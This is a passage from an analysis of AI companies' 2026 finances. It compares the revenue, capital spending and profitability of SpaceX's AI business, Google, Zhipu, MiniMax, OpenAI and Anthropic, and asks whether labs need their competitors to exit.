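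The published breakdown puts an upper limit on what Grok earns. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) gives $538 million for advertising and $7.022 billion for "solutions and infrastructure". Subtracting the $5.028 billion from the second figure leaves about $2 billion, which includes rent from Google and the start-up Reflection AI, sales of Cursor, which SpaceX bought, and revenue from Grok.

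SpaceX's AI business probably made a small operating profit in the third quarter. The satellite internet business earned $2.37 billion, so AI and rockets together earned about $0.4 billion, assuming SpaceX had no large costs outside its three businesses. In the second quarter, the AI business alone lost $1.26 billion, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. Without the $5.028 billion and with the same costs, SpaceX would have had an operating loss of about $2.2 billion.

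SpaceX's profit is therefore poor evidence that selling models is profitable, since much of it comes from what Anthropic pays SpaceX for compute. According to EconoTimes, the analyst Craig Moffett argues that the AI boom ultimately needs businesses outside the technology sector to pay for AI. SpaceX's filing doesn't show how much of its AI revenue comes from such businesses.

Operating profit also understates how much a company is spending when it builds quickly. The AI business spent $16.44 billion on equipment and buildings in the quarter, which would add only about $3.3 billion a year to costs if spread over five years. SpaceX expects to roughly double its total capital spending in the fourth quarter, to between $35 billion and $40 billion (Boucher, 2026, *SpaceX Q3 2026*). If Anthropic left in the spring of 2027, SpaceX would need another large tenant or much more demand for Grok.

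### Google's models inside a profitable company

Google doesn't need its models to make money soon. Its parent company, Alphabet, had an operating profit of $40.58 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Google Cloud, which rents out compute and sells software and access to the Gemini models, contributed $11.12 billion of that, up from $3.59 billion a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

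Google Cloud's 36% operating margin doesn't prove that AI models are profitable, because Cloud also sells storage, databases and office software. Sales of complete systems built on Google's TPU chips were "a meaningful contributor" to its growth, according to Haranas (2026) in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*. Alphabet also records the cost of developing its general AI models as a company-wide expense, so Cloud's margin leaves out much of the cost of training Gemini.

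Developers' payments for Gemini are probably a small part of Cloud's revenue. By late October, developers were using nearly 32 billion tokens a minute (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*), or about 4.2 quadrillion a quarter. At an average of 50 cents per million tokens, their payments would come to $2.1 billion, or 7% of Cloud's revenue. The price is a guess, and doubling it would double the share.

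Google's clearest advantage is that it doesn't pay another company's profit margin when it uses its own data centres. If Anthropic's suppliers earn the same 36% on what they charge it, about $3.6 billion of its $9.86 billion third-quarter compute bill was their profit. Without that cost, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $3 billion. The real saving would be smaller, because suppliers probably accept lower margins on very large contracts and Anthropic would have to raise the money to build its own data centres.

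Google's compute isn't free either. Google can't rent Anthropic a TPU that it is using to train Gemini. Alphabet can also no longer pay to build enough TPUs out of its own cash flow. Gerut (2026) reports in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* that the company spent $51.4 billion on capital projects in the third quarter and had free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion. In June it raised $84.8 billion by selling shares.

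Alphabet's own operations still covered more than 80% of the quarter's capital spending, so the analyst Luke Lango exaggerated when he wrote that it was paying for AI "with shareholders' money instead of its own cash". But Alphabet expects capital spending to rise from $200 billion in 2026 to $300 billion in 2027, and its filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. Those commitments exceed Anthropic's $900.9 billion, although Alphabet's revenue is about seven and a half times Anthropic's.

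Unlike Anthropic, Google also has a search business to protect. Search advertising pays for much of its AI work, and people who get answers from a chatbot may search less. Search revenue grew 12% in the third quarter, down from 19% in the first, and Gerut quotes an investor's fear of "AI cannibalizing the franchise". Gemini could be worth building at a loss if it stopped users from leaving for ChatGPT, so Google may never need to show that its models make a profit.

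### Low prices at Zhipu and MiniMax

Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, published accounts before Anthropic did because both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. They charge much less than Anthropic for access to their models and release many of them as open models. Their listing prospectuses show costs far above revenue.

Zhipu took in about 191 million yuan ($27 million) in the first half of 2025, mostly from organisations that run its models on their own computers. It spent more than eight times as much, about 1.6 billion yuan, on research and development. MiniMax depends more on consumer apps, which it sells largely outside China. In the first nine months of 2025, it had an adjusted net loss of $186 million on revenue of about $53 million, a loss of about $3.50 per dollar of revenue.

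Gross margins were about 50% at Zhipu and 23% at MiniMax, so both made money on their sales before paying for research. But their sales were so small that even a cheap training programme was expensive for them. Anthropic, at its third-quarter rate, takes in $53 million in about seven hours.

These figures are more than a year old, which is a long time for companies growing this quickly. They still show that a developer can lose more per dollar than Anthropic while spending a small fraction of what Anthropic spends, but not whether low prices would work at a much larger scale.

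### What the labs have in common

| | Main customers | Chips | Latest operating result | Source of funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Businesses | Mostly leased, many designed by Google or Amazon | −$0.57 billion, third quarter of 2026 | Customers, share sales and suppliers that invest |
| OpenAI | Businesses (just over half of revenue) and consumers | Mostly rented, much of it from Microsoft | −$10.9 billion before share-based pay, third quarter of 2026 | Investors and customers |
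| xAI (SpaceX) | Other AI developers that rent compute | Owned, largely bought from Nvidia | About +$0.4 billion for AI and rockets together, third quarter of 2026 | Rent, satellite internet and debt |
| Google | Advertisers and cloud customers | Own designs | +$11.1 billion for Cloud, third quarter of 2026; none published for Gemini | Alphabet's profits and a share sale |
| Zhipu | Chinese organisations | Rented | −1.75 billion yuan (adjusted net loss), first half of 2025 | Investors, then its listing |
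| MiniMax | Consumers, largely outside China | Rented | −$0.19 billion (adjusted net loss), first nine months of 2025 | Investors, then its listing |

All six companies have to keep paying for new models and face rivals that cut prices. Anthropic and OpenAI also have enormous compute contracts with suppliers that want a profit of their own. Google and SpaceX instead risk owning data centres that their tenants no longer want.

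Anthropic's best advantage is that customers who use Claude more also pay more. OpenAI is gaining the same advantage as its business sales grow, but Zhipu, which already sells mainly to organisations, shows that it doesn't guarantee a profit. Anthropic's growth rate is harder to copy. In the year to the third quarter, OpenAI's revenue almost tripled, while Anthropic's rose about twelvefold.

Anthropic's accounts show that a lab can get close to profit without its own chips or a rich parent company, but not that a typical lab will. Only one other large lab has separate accounts, and its losses still exceed its revenue.

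### Whether a lab needs its rivals to leave

Anthropic made its operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 while all of these competitors were still in business, so it didn't need any of them to leave the market to make a profit. In the third quarter, Anthropic and OpenAI each grew their revenue by almost half, and OpenAI's share of the combined total stayed at about 37%. Both could grow because customers were spending more on AI overall.

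OpenAI gained ground late in the quarter. At the end of September, its run rate was about $50 billion and Anthropic's was an estimated $71 billion, which gave OpenAI about 41% of the two labs' combined total. If the market's growth slows, each lab's gains will increasingly have to come from other labs.

OpenAI's customers currently pay less than half of what the company spends, even before counting share-based pay. Investors cover the rest, which lets OpenAI charge less than it would if it had to live on its revenue. Anthropic's customers had a similar subsidy in 2025. As long as investors are willing to keep subsidizing prices, a lab that tries to live on its revenue has to compete with those subsidized prices.

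If OpenAI closed and half of its $10 billion in quarterly sales went to Anthropic, Anthropic would keep about 15 cents of each new dollar, or $750 million a quarter, assuming compute and other cash costs stayed at their third-quarter share of revenue. If losing its main rival also let Anthropic charge existing customers 10% more without losing any, it would earn another $1.7 billion. Fewer rivals would therefore help Anthropic mainly by letting it raise prices, and it could get much of the same benefit if OpenAI stayed in business and raised its own prices.

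Google is the least likely to leave the market. Alphabet's operating profit in the third quarter was nearly four times OpenAI's adjusted loss, so it could afford to run Gemini at a heavy loss for years. Chinese open models would also remain available if their developers failed, although they would gradually fall behind if no one paid for new ones. A lab that plans to profit by outlasting its competitors would therefore have to outlast Google, which can fund its models from advertising.
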